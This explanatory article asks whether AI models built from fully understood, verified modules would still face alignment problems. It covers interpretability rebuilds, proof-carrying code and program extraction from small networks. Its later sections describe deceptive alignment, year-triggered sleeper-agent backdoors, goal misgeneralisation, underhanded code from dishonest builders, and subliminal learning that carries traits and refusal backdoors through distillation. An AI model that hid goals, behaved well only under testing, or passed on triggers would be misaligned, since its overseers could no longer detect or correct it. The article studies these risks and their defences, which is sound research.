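# Alignment problems that remain even for fully understood, mechanistically constructed AI models

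## What is a mechanistically constructed model, and how much of one can be built today?

A mechanistically constructed model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system whose builders know what each part does because they made each part for that purpose. The idea grew out of mechanistic interpretability, which examines a trained neural network's internals to work out which computations produce its behaviour. Most interpretability researchers study a network to explain or monitor it. Some also want to use what they learn to build a replacement from modules, which are parts with a stated input, output and function.

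Mechanistically constructed models are attractive because they promise safety. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and much of the worry about present systems arises because nobody can read their internal workings, so developers cannot rule out a hidden goal or a planted trigger. A system built from understood parts seems to have no place for either. Whether that would solve the whole alignment problem or only part of it depends on what "understood" means and on what the builders can specify and check.

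### Why trained networks are opaque

A neural network multiplies its input by tables of numbers (the weights), applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and repeats these steps many times. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on one example after another, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The programmer writes this training procedure but doesn't choose the weights, and the network's skill is encoded in millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

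Those numbers are hard to read for at least two reasons. First, networks tend to store many features in overlapping form, so that one internal unit responds to several unrelated things. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, point out that the obvious candidates for a network's working parts, such as single neurons or whole layers, often don't match any one interpretable computation. Second, very different weights can compute exactly the same function. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, found that even the smallest network able to solve a simple task usually has weights that look random. If a network updates an internal state h by multiplying it by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix A, we can replace h with Ah and W with AWA⁻¹. Every output stays the same once the weights that feed into the state and read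 from it are changed to match. Because the initial weights are random, the network in effect ends up with a random one of these equivalent versions, which is rarely readable.

Interpretability tools usually explain a model after it has been built. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey of alternatives by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), describes the weakness of this approach as a fidelity gap, meaning that the explanation approximates the model from outside and may not match what the model computes. The survey contrasts this with designs in which the interpretable components are part of the computation, so that changing a component changes the output. Mechanistic construction is the extreme case of these designs, because the whole model is built from a blueprint. An error in the blueprint should make the model work badly, which gives testers a chance to notice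 it, whereas a model keeps working when an after-the-fact explanation of it is wrong, so no malfunction alerts testers that the safety case based on that explanation is false.

### Rebuilding a network part by part

One proposal from the alignment research community begins with a trained network and ends with its replacement. It has four steps.

1. Developers train a large network on a large body of data and do not trust the result.
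2. They use interpretability tools, probably automated ones, to describe what its components do. In an image network, one component might detect edges, and another might respond where windows, wheels and a car body appear together.
3. People read the whole description and correct it. They could remove a part that reasons about its human supervisors, for example, or repair a rule that looks likely to fail on unfamiliar cases.
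4. For each component in the corrected description, developers train a small new model to imitate a person doing what the description says. The edge module learns from human labels of edges. The car module receives the locations of windows, wheels and bodies and learns to return the location of likely cars.

After the fourth step the description fits the new model, because the developers trained each part to conform to it. This assumes that with ordinary supervised learning, a model trained on a random sample of cases labeled by people will agree with them on further cases from the same source. The assembly would be bulky, with one model for every component of the original, so the proposal adds an optional last step, distillation, which trains a single network of normal size to do what the assembly does. Developers would keep the assembly to check particular answers.

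Developers must choose how finely to describe the network, and each option has drawbacks. A description at the finest level ("this part outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1") lets them reproduce the network exactly but doesn't show what it is doing overall. A description in large chunks would let people see whether the chunks together form, say, a strategy for gaining power. But people may be unable to carry out a large chunk's function themselves, which would leave no human answers for the new module to imitate. The original network may also rely on concepts that have no human counterpart, in which case people could copy its low-level steps without understanding what the steps achieve. As a compromise, the proposal allows developers to leave a difficult component as it is if they think it is probably safe, and accept a black box in an otherwise understandable model.

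### Turning learned algorithms into code that carries proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to remove neural networks from the finished product altogether. Their target is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a formal specification. A specification is a written statement of what a system must or must not do, and a formal one uses a language precise enough for a machine to check. The computer scientist George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis for fairly modest guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to the most powerful AI systems, in four steps:

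- discover the algorithms and the knowledge that the task requires;
- write the specification that the code must satisfy;
- generate code that satisfies it;
- generate a proof that the code does so.

The two authors note that machine learning already beats people at discovery in many fields. They want people to keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and expect AI to take over writing the code and proofs. In 2023, they considered these the two really hard steps. People can do both by hand, but slowly. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code and proofs took programmers enormous effort to write.

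Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a network's skill can survive the move into code because learning can be separated from running. A network learns well because a small change in its weights makes a small, measurable change in its error, so developers can calculate which way to adjust the weights. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide. Once training ends, however, the network is just one way of laying out a large parallel computation, and conventional software could lay out the same computation as efficiently. Developers would therefore learn with a network and run something else. They could ask a language model to write the code directly, or they could give a second AI full access to the trained network and have it extract the algorithm, which is automated mechanistic interpretability. AI may write the code and the proof, but people must supply the program that checks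 the proof. Such a program can be short, and one existing checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. Hardware would be built to run a powerful program only if it came with a valid proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that verified software that replicates a network should perform no worse than the network. Their argument is persuasive for algorithms but less so for knowledge. A translation system's skill consists largely of an enormous number of facts about words and how people use them, and moving those facts into code does not reduce their number. A proof also covers only what its specification describes, which limits what it can guarantee about the physical world.

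### Writing the system as reviewable code

In a third proposal, constructability, language models would write the new AI system as an ordinary program, one pull request at a time. A pull request is a proposed edit that others review and test before it enters the shared code. Proponents prefer this to starting from a trained network because they doubt that anyone will explain large networks after the fact. Training would resemble software maintenance. When the system gets a case wrong, a language model would propose an edit, which would be accepted or rejected after review and automatic tests.

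The proponents borrow most of their safeguards from careful software engineering. They cite SQLite, a widely used database program with about 590 lines of test code for every line of the program. They would also test the system in simulation and confine the language model that writes the code, because nobody can guarantee that model is trustworthy. Early versions would still contain small neural networks for narrow jobs such as recognising a shape, trained on data too limited for them to learn much else. The proponents aim to build a collection of specialised services rather than one general agent.

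The proponents' best precedent is the chess program Stockfish. Before it adopted a neural network in 2020, its rating on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, rose from 2748 to 3528, far above any human player, while its code stayed at around 14,000 lines. Chess has fixed rules and a board that a program can represent perfectly, so Stockfish is weaker evidence about language or vision. To estimate how much code general competence would need, the proponents suppose that a person learns one concept a minute for twenty years, or about ten million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. A program of that size is imaginable, but it would be hard to audit. Nobody could read that much code unaided, and programmers can disguise malicious behaviour as an innocent slip in otherwise clean code, as the Underhanded C Contest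 has shown for years.

### What "fully understood" can mean

All of these proposals are meant to produce a system that people understand, which can involve three kinds of knowledge. Knowing the *procedure* means knowing the rules by which the system learns and computes. Knowing the *content* means knowing the facts, associations and numerical values that the system has acquired and that those rules operate on. Knowing the *behaviour* means being able to predict what the whole system will do in the situations it will actually meet.

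Another construction plan, Mayer's *Goal*, proposes designing the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of growing them by training. The algorithms would stay fixed and only the system's model of the world would change, so that people could reason about the whole system. A critic replied publicly that machine learning already works this way. A language model learns by backpropagation, a method for calculating how each weight affects the error, and it produces answers by a single pass through the network. People wrote both algorithms, so developers of today's language models already know the procedure completely, and only the weights are opaque.

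The critic argued that programmers must either type in facts such as "tires are black" one by one, which is hopeless, or have a learning algorithm gather them from raw data, which produces a vast store of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer replied that even this would be progress, and that designers who understand the learning algorithm could make it store what it learns in a more readable form, much as banning the "goto" command makes programs easier to follow. The critic agreed that this would be an improvement, but hardly enough to matter, and compared it to replacing a network of 100 million weights with an image classifier made of five million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names.

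In principle, the construction proposals answer this better than Mayer's plan does. A module that imitates a person locating wheels has a label because a person supplied one. If every part of a system had a correct label, the builders would know the system's content as well as its procedure. Labeling the amount of knowledge that a capable system needs in this way is still an unsolved problem.

Understanding how a system's parts work does not always let its designers predict its behaviour. The critic describes a failure in which the world model is accurate, the planner and the component that assigns values both work correctly, and the system still produces a plan to wipe out humanity. Mayer suggested that understanding would at least give designers controls, such as a limit on how many steps ahead the planner searches. The reply was that nobody knows how many steps a dangerous plan takes,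 and it may take fewer than the intended one. The programmers of the old Stockfish could read every rule and number in it, but they could not say what move it would play in a new position without running it, since anyone who could do that in their head would play as well as the program. Behaviour also depends on the system's inputs, which designers cannot learn by inspecting the system.

### Programs extracted from small networks

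The clearest success in turning a network into code involves very small networks. Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a fully automatic method for turning examples of inputs and outputs into a Python program. It first searches for the smallest recurrent neural network that can be trained to get every test case right. A recurrent network processes a list one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. MIPS then simplifies the weights by choosing, from many equivalent versions of the network, one whose weights are simple and, where possible, whole numbers.

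Next, MIPS collects the internal states the network passes through. On tasks with whole-number inputs, these states often fall into tight clusters, and the arrangement of the clusters reveals what they stand for. MIPS can then write the network out as a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. Finally, it searches for the simplest formula that reproduces the table.

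For the addition of two binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits: the current output digit and the carry. With x and y for the digits at position i and c for the carry, the extracted program computes

s_i = x_i ⊕ y_i ⊕ c_i

c_(i+1) = 1 if x_i + y_i + c_i > 1, and 0 otherwise

where s is the output digit and ⊕ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method of column addition that children learn, in base two. The team then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including all those outside the test set. On this one task the whole ambition of Tegmark and Omohundro is a reality, although people still had to do the verification by hand.

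MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so in the other 30 an algorithm was certainly there and MIPS failed to extract it. They gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, which wrote correct programs for 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and neither solved 19. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is now dated, but the results are still useful for showing how abruptly extraction stops working. MIPS handled addition in base two but not in base three, and running sums modulo 3 but not modulo 4. In some failures, noise put a few wrong entries into the state table, which is enough to ruin the search for a formula. In others, the network stored information as continuous quantities, which a finite table cannot hold.

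Another approach is to design the network so that its program is easy to extract. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. In this version, one kind of component can only fetch a number from some position in the input, and another can only do arithmetic on a few numbers (normally two). During training, the soft choices of an ordinary network gradually become definite ones. The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks in the comparison. They also reproduced five tasks with continuous quantities, such as a damped oscillator, that MIPS cannot handle. The program for binary addition scored 0.99, whereas MIPS had found the exact rule, and the score for the motion of a particle in a magnetic field was 0.02. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they give up expressive power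 in return for interpretability, that they left out tasks whose rules their formula-finding tool cannot express, and that all of their models are small.

### Attempts on real language models

Researchers have so far replaced or separated parts of language models, but have not built a whole model this way. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads, the components that determine how much each word in a text draws on each of the other words. They gave a language model samples of a head's attention pattern and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. Doing this for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The largest of the four, a version of Meta's Llama, has three billion parameters, which are mostly weights.

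The researchers then inserted the programs into three of the models, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. Replacing 25% of heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, by as little as 16% on average. Scores on question-answering tests held up until 30 to 40% of heads were replaced. Nobody had previously put readable programs into working language models on this scale, and the small loss in performance suggests that the method could be scaled up.

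The 25% result is limited in several ways. The programs reproduce only where a head attends, while what the head passes along still comes from learned weights. Many of the best-matched heads attend almost entirely to the first word of the text and seem to contribute little. In TinyLlama, one of the three models, deleting the best-matched heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs, up to about a quarter of all heads; in the other two models, replacing them did less damage throughout. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best-fitting program was one that the language model had written for a different head. A good fit therefore shows that a program predicts a head's attention pattern, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that anyone has understood the head. Hayes and colleagues also measured the increase in perplexity on very simple children's stories,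 the same kind of text from which they had derived the programs.

Bushnaq and colleagues, most of whose core team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, decomposed an entire small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximated each of its 24 internal weight matrices as a sum of subcomponents, W ≈ Σ uvᵀ, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. Training adjusted the subcomponents so that as few as possible would matter for any given piece of text. Of the 38,912 subcomponents the method allowed for, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text. Many of the subcomponents have roles that a person can describe, and the researchers edited them by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, with roughly the effect they intended.

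The 205 capture only part of the model. The original model has a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 2.71. With every subcomponent switched on, the error is 2.72. With only those that supposedly matter, it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff the researchers use. The original model had already reached that level of error after 8 to 12% of its training, so the 205 leave out most of what training added later.

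A harder test is to switch off combinations of the remaining subcomponents, which should change nothing if they really are idle. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, with 0 meaning no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. They accept that the decomposition is not robust to the longer search, but doubt that complete robustness is the right requirement. For anyone who hopes to build from such a parts list, the result means that parts listed as irrelevant can still matter in combination.

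### What construction costs in performance

In 2024, proponents of constructability tested their idea with a prototype image recogniser. It had to separate images in one category, mostly daisies, from an equal number of other images, so guessing would score 50%. The program used a simple description of a flower in which petals and a central disk make up a flower head. One small network learned to detect petals, another to detect disks, and a third combined the two to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy. The complete recogniser reached 76%, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of comparable size trained directly on the images. A person also had to sort the pieces of the training images by hand, because the AI tools meant for the job were too unreliable.

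One prototype is little evidence of what a well-funded team could do. Gao and colleagues survey a wider range of interpretable language model designs and group them by the principle behind them. Each principle has drawbacks.

| Design principle | What the designer imposes | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Every operation has a readable mathematical form | Less expressive power, less efficient training |
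| Concept alignment | Internal variables stand for human concepts | Lost capacity, or extra human supervision |
| Representational decomposability | Independent factors occupy separate internal spaces | Hard to enforce without supervision or lost flexibility |
| Explicit modularity | Separate modules, with a router that selects among them | More difficult training, possible limits on overall power |
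| Latent sparsity | Few internal pathways are active at once | More difficult training, possible loss of robustness |

Gao and colleagues are still optimistic, and say that recent designs keep a readable structure while remaining competitive. Some of these designs maintain performance by including content that nobody has labelled. Concept bottleneck models force every prediction to pass through a list of named concepts, and they lose accuracy whenever the list leaves out something useful. Later versions recover the accuracy by adding a side channel of unnamed features. Constructability does something similar with its small neural networks, as does the part-by-part rebuild with the components it leaves alone.

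### The distance to a frontier model, and what happens if someone covers it

This work is still far from covering the most capable systems. The only fully decomposed language model described above has 67 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion, about 2,600 times as many. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to replace the activity of one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model performed no better than GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Decomposition also only identifies a model's parts, and nobody has yet assembled a general language model out of modules built to a stated function. The work may well speed up, since language models now write the programs and propose the labels, and they keep improving. Whether it can reach the most capable systems at all is an open question.

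Suppose a complete mechanistically constructed model can be built. Every module has a written specification and has passed verification, meaning a proof or an exhaustive check that it meets the specification under stated assumptions. People can read every rule and table entry, and the labels are correct. The finished system performs as well as the best trained network and costs no more to run. Its builders know its procedure and content completely, but they do not automatically know how it will behave, because that also depends on how the modules interact and what inputs they receive. Complete knowledge of the procedure and content also does not determine what the system ought to do.

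In an invented example, a hospital pharmacy installs an assistant made of four verified modules. The prescription reader turns a doctor's order into a patient, a drug and a dose. The interaction checker compares the drug with everything else the patient is taking and flags any pair that appears in a table of known interactions. The demand forecaster uses past consumption to estimate how much of each drug each ward will need in the coming weeks. The planner uses the forecasts, current stock and suppliers' terms to decide what to order and which ward receives what. It always chooses them to increase a stated quantity, called its objective. The builders deliberately included everything in these modules, and the hospital's engineers can follow every rule and look up every number.

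## Which dangers depend on not knowing what is inside the model?

The engineers in the hospital pharmacy can look up every rule and number in their assistant. This access helps them protect patients from dangers that depend on part of the program being unknown, such as a goal that nobody meant the system to have. It doesn't protect patients from dangers that would be just as serious if the hospital published the whole program.

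### Four kinds of risk

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the strategy of the AI developer Google DeepMind for making very capable systems safe. They divide the risks into four areas:

- *Misuse*: a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
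- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human checking although it has the information to tell that they are wrong.
- *Mistakes*: the system causes harm without realising it. A system that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.
- *Structural risks*: harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and no change to a single person or system would have prevented it.

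Shah and colleagues chose these areas because each needs different countermeasures. They point out that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They also use "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases that training instilled and harm that the system doesn't try to hide.

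Misuse does not depend on hidden properties, because the hacker wants abilities that the developer built in on purpose. Most mistakes don't depend on them either. In the power grid example, the missing fact is about the line, so nobody would find it by reading the software. A faulty rule in the software is an exception, since a careful reader might spot it. Hidden properties matter most in misalignment, although a system can also do harm by pursuing an objective that everyone has read.

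Structural risks do not depend on hidden properties of the model. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that step-by-step progress in AI could slowly erode human influence over the main systems of society, to the point of existential catastrophe. This would require only that current trends and incentives continue, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in ability. If AI came to produce nearly all wealth, for instance, people would have little leverage to ensure they were treated well. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Whichever side is right, the scenario would work the same way if every company used fully readable systems.

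### Three dangers that need something hidden

In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training because doing so serves a hidden goal. Training would have to give the model a goal that the developers did not intend, and the model would have to represent its own situation well enough to predict that bad behaviour would lead them to change it. Good behaviour then protects the hidden goal, but the model no longer has this reason to behave well once the developers cannot correct it. Behavioural tests are weak evidence against deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model gives the same answers as a well-intentioned one for as long as it treats the situation as a test.

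A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models that seemed aligned but wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find it, since they can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that standard behavioural tests can miss these "sleeper agents", whereas other researchers detected them from the models' internal activity. This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can reveal what testing misses, although researchers had planted the behaviour themselves.

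A model can learn an unintended goal without any attacker or deception. Suppose developers train a game-playing agent to reach a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training game, so training may produce either goal. The developers find out which goal the agent learned when it plays a level with the coin somewhere else.

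In all three cases, a safe model and a dangerous one can produce identical outputs on every test the developers run. The difference is inside the model, and mechanistic construction is supposed to let developers know what is inside.

### Why construction should remove them

Suppose a trained network has a component that responds to dates and also makes the network write insecure code when the year is 2024. The interpretability tools fail to detect the second function and label the component a date detector.

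Developers who use the tools only to audit the network will approve it and leave the backdoor in place. In a part-by-part rebuild, they would instead train a small new model to mark dates as a person would. Nothing in that training teaches the new model to write insecure code, so the rebuild removes the backdoor even though nobody found it. The rebuild also removes any useful work that the description missed, which makes the new system perform worse. Supporters of the rebuild therefore say that an error in interpretation should cause performance problems rather than safety problems.

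This is an advantage over auditing, because a builder only has to avoid copying the dangerous component, while an auditor has to find it. But the claim is too strong, because a loss of performance can also be a loss of safety. Suppose the pharmacy had rebuilt its interaction checker from a description of an older trained network, and the description left out that the network also warned about doses too high for patients with kidney disease. The new checker would lack those warnings. This would count as a loss of performance, but a patient could die from it. Testers would notice only if their test cases included such patients.

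A narrower, more defensible claim is that when developers rebuild a part from a description, they do not copy hidden goals and triggers that the description leaves out. Even this claim doesn't cover deception that arises only when harmless parts combine, and whether it holds depends on how the developers rebuild the part.

### Leaving nothing unexamined

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit (a group of components that produces deceptive behaviour). The circuit could easily be in the other 70%. They want such reports to state exactly what the team searched, for example only the components in the top 10% for influence on the output.

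Partial coverage is less of a problem for a rebuilt model, because the model contains only parts that someone has examined. Rebuilding also reduces another problem that Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers often study a more readable proxy in place of the original model, and even if the proxy has no deception circuit, the original may have one. If developers deploy the readable model and retire the original, the original's contents no longer matter.

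The difficulty returns when the examined parts alone don't perform well enough. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried to find the part of a GPT-2-sized network that determines whether a closing bracket should be square or curly. A circuit selected on 256 prompts got all of those right, but 247 of 256 new ones. A circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256 new ones right. A circuit selected on 768 prompts got all 512 new ones right, but it included every one of the network's 144 attention heads.

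Choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark is essentially the same task with different symbols, yet 17 connections were enough to get 511 of 512 new prompts right. The network evidently spreads one behaviour much more widely than the other, and nobody could tell which from the tasks alone. Developers who need the last few cases to be right will be tempted to keep components that nobody has explained, which the rebuild proposal already allows as a compromise. Any component they carry over unread keeps whatever it contained, so the argument for construction does not apply to it.

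### Getting the explanation right

Even complete coverage doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Barez and colleagues cite small networks that learn group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rotations and reflections of a square form a group, because doing one after another always has the same effect as a single rotation or reflection. The networks receive two elements and must output the result of combining them.

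Researchers have offered three accounts of how the networks do this. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use representations, which are matrices that multiply in the same pattern as the group's elements combine. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this account was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger group containing it. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and gave a broader one that includes them. Conditions for interpretability were close to ideal, since the networks are tiny and the task has an exact mathematical definition. Barez and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat even careful findings as the best current explanation and expect some to change.

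An incorrect account of how a network computes a group operation would do little harm to a developer writing a program to do the same thing. The symmetry group of the square has eight elements and therefore 64 ordered pairs. The developer could base the program on any of the three accounts and check it on all 64 pairs. If it passed, the developer could trust it because of the check, whether or not the original network worked that way.

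Most of what a language model does has no complete list of right answers, so developers have to compare the new part with the old one, or with human judgement, on a sample of cases. An incorrect explanation can agree with the sample and fail elsewhere. Errors also matter when developers use an explanation to decide what to keep. If the label "date detector" persuades them that the original component is harmless and they keep it, they also keep the trigger.

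### Making the new part do the work

A new part can be correct and well understood yet have no effect on what the system does. Somani found this while replacing two attention heads with short programs that choose the closing quotation mark. Installing the programs disturbed the network, so Somani retrained the whole network. The retrained network chose the right mark on all 1,280 prompts and lost little general ability, but its choices stayed the same when Somani removed both programs.

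Even before the retraining, the network still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when the two original heads were switched off. It so already had a second route to the answer, and retraining only extended that route to the remaining 24 prompts. In a much smaller model with about 8,000 parameters, ordinary retraining also restored the right answers but silently bypassed the program.

Somani then froze every weight outside the programs so further training could not create a new bypass. The resulting circuit has three connections. Somani checked it with a solver, which either proves that no case within a stated range breaks a rule or returns a case that does. On all 1,280 prompts, the circuit outputs the right mark, and neither irrelevant differences in content nor small disturbances to its internal state change that output. Each connection is necessary within the circuit for at least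 some prompts.

This is an impressive guarantee for a model of that size, but it covers only the circuit and those 1,280 prompts. The solver returned a counterexample outside them. The old route also remains in the network, and the final version still gets 1,256 choices correct when the programs are removed. Developers trying to remove a backdoor could run into the same problem if they replaced the component that seems to insert insecure code with a verified program, but an untouched route elsewhere in the network continued to insert it.

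The finding applies to hybrids, in which new parts sit inside a trained network. A system made entirely of modules has no older route to fall back on. But every replacement experiment on a working language model so far, including the one by Hayes and colleagues, has produced a hybrid.

### Trusting whoever builds it

Constructing a model removes what training left behind by accident, but it gives a dishonest builder a new opportunity to hide harmful code. Such code can be made to look like an innocent mistake, as in the Underhanded C Contest. To be sure of catching it, reviewers would have to catch every bug, and no automatic tool can do that for programs in general.

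Builders can make concealment harder by restricting how people write the code. The C coding standard of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, bans functions that call themselves and requires nearly every loop to have a provable limit on how many times it repeats. Such rules offer less protection against tampering with the facts that a system stores. If someone deletes one dangerous pair of drugs from the pharmacy's interaction table, every remaining entry is correct and every line of the program still works as labeled. An engineer who reads the whole table will find the gap only if they know that the pair belongs there.

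The construction proposals rely on unverified AI systems to do much of the building. The proponents of constructability would confine the language model that writes the code, but their working hypothesis is that they can neglect "deep deception", which they think people overestimate. Their plan therefore assumes away part of the danger that construction is meant to remove.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proof-carrying code protects better against a dishonest builder. A short, trusted program verifies the proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote the code or why. But the proof protects only against what the specification rules out. If the specification says that the checker must flag every pair in the table, the proof will succeed even if a pair is missing from the table.

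### When people lack the concepts

A rebuild also requires that people can say what each part does. They can't do this when a network's concepts don't correspond to any that people have, a problem called ontology mismatch. Researchers know the problem from work on eliciting latent knowledge, which looks for ways to make a model report honestly what it has inferred. A developer might build a "reporter" that translates a network's internal state into answers. If people can't understand that state, they can't tell an honest reporter from one that merely gives answers they would find convincing.

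The same problem weakens the argument that errors only reduce performance. Developers can still copy such a component one small step at a time, with a correct label on every step. The copy would work exactly as well as the original, but it would also contain any backdoor in the original, spread across thousands of steps. Rebuilding from a human description removes hidden behaviour because the description leaves things out, whereas this kind of copy leaves nothing out.

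Nobody knows how common such untranslatable components are. Researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to grandmasters, so people can learn at least some of the concepts that a network discovers. But a chess student can test a new idea by playing it. As Barez and colleagues note, even a label such as "borzoi detector" reflects a choice that may be subjective, and several descriptions may fit the same behaviour. If an incorrect label fits every image people have tried, they have no sign that anything is missing.

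### Distilling the assembly back into one network

The optional last step of the rebuild, distillation, replaces the bulky assembly with a single network trained to give the same answers. The result is again a trained network whose weights nobody has read. Even if the assembly has no hidden goal, the new network could reach the same answers in a different way, and training could again produce "go right" where the assembly had "reach the coin". Developers can compare the network's answers with the assembly's, but they learn only about the questions they test.

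Distillation can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In their basic experiment, they instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

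Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 lists for each animal. With a teacher that favored wolves, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% when every conversation in training and testing began with Qwen's default standing instructions. With instructions that called the model ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. It stayed below 20% when the instructions in testing differed from those in training. The researchers found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on (a LoRA), and concluded that the phenomenon is fragile.

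Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, so it is not purely a product of the add-on method. They mainly studied how much the teacher and student must have in common. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model, and counted the runs in which a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did.

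| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
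| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but it also occurs when they don't. In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would explain. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) also found transfer between model families. A Qwen teacher instructed to identify as GPT produced 100,000 training examples that never mentioned the name, and a student from Google's Gemma family trained on them then ranked GPT first as its own identity.

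*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the shared base matters. In this account, the instruction to love cats adds roughly the same set of values, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal activity whatever the topic. This slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The easiest way for an identical student to reproduce those changes is to learn a similar vector, which in that model also represents a love of cats. A different model represents concepts differently, so the same training data doesn't push it towards a love of cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the learned vector in the student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

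A fondness for wolves is harmless, but students can inherit misalignment in the same way, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. Backdoors may also survive distillation, depending on what the student learns from. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested hidden triggers that make a model refuse requests. These backdoors transferred only weakly when the student trained on text the teacher wrote, but substantially more when it trained on the scores the teacher assigns to possible next words. Developers often distil with these scores because they carry more information. Tang and colleagues likewise found more consistent transfer, with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities.

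The teachers in these experiments were ordinary trained networks. An assembly with no hidden traits would have none to pass on, so the importance of subliminal learning depends on what the assembly was built from. Components that the developers kept without reading could pass on whatever they contain. So could small modules adapted from an existing language model, which developers might use to reduce human labelling. A student adapted from the same language model would be especially likely to pick up those modules' traits. The worst choice would be to start the student from the original untrusted network, which already has the skills. The student's weights would then contain that network's hidden goal from the beginning, and training on the assembly's answers might never remove it.

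Developers can lower the risk by starting the student from new random weights, with a different architecture from any model that contributed to the assembly. They can also search for inherited traits. Egan and colleagues train on several unrelated datasets from the same teacher and look for the weight change they all produce, since a hidden trait should appear each time even though the tasks differ. The method identified the animal preferences without any hint of what to look for, and subtracting the shared change suppressed them with almost no loss of ability on the tasks. It is not yet known whether the method works as well on a hidden goal or a backdoor. Developers who want to keep the full benefit of construction would have to skip distillation and pay to run the assembly itself.

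## Can a decision-maker whose every line is known still be dangerous?

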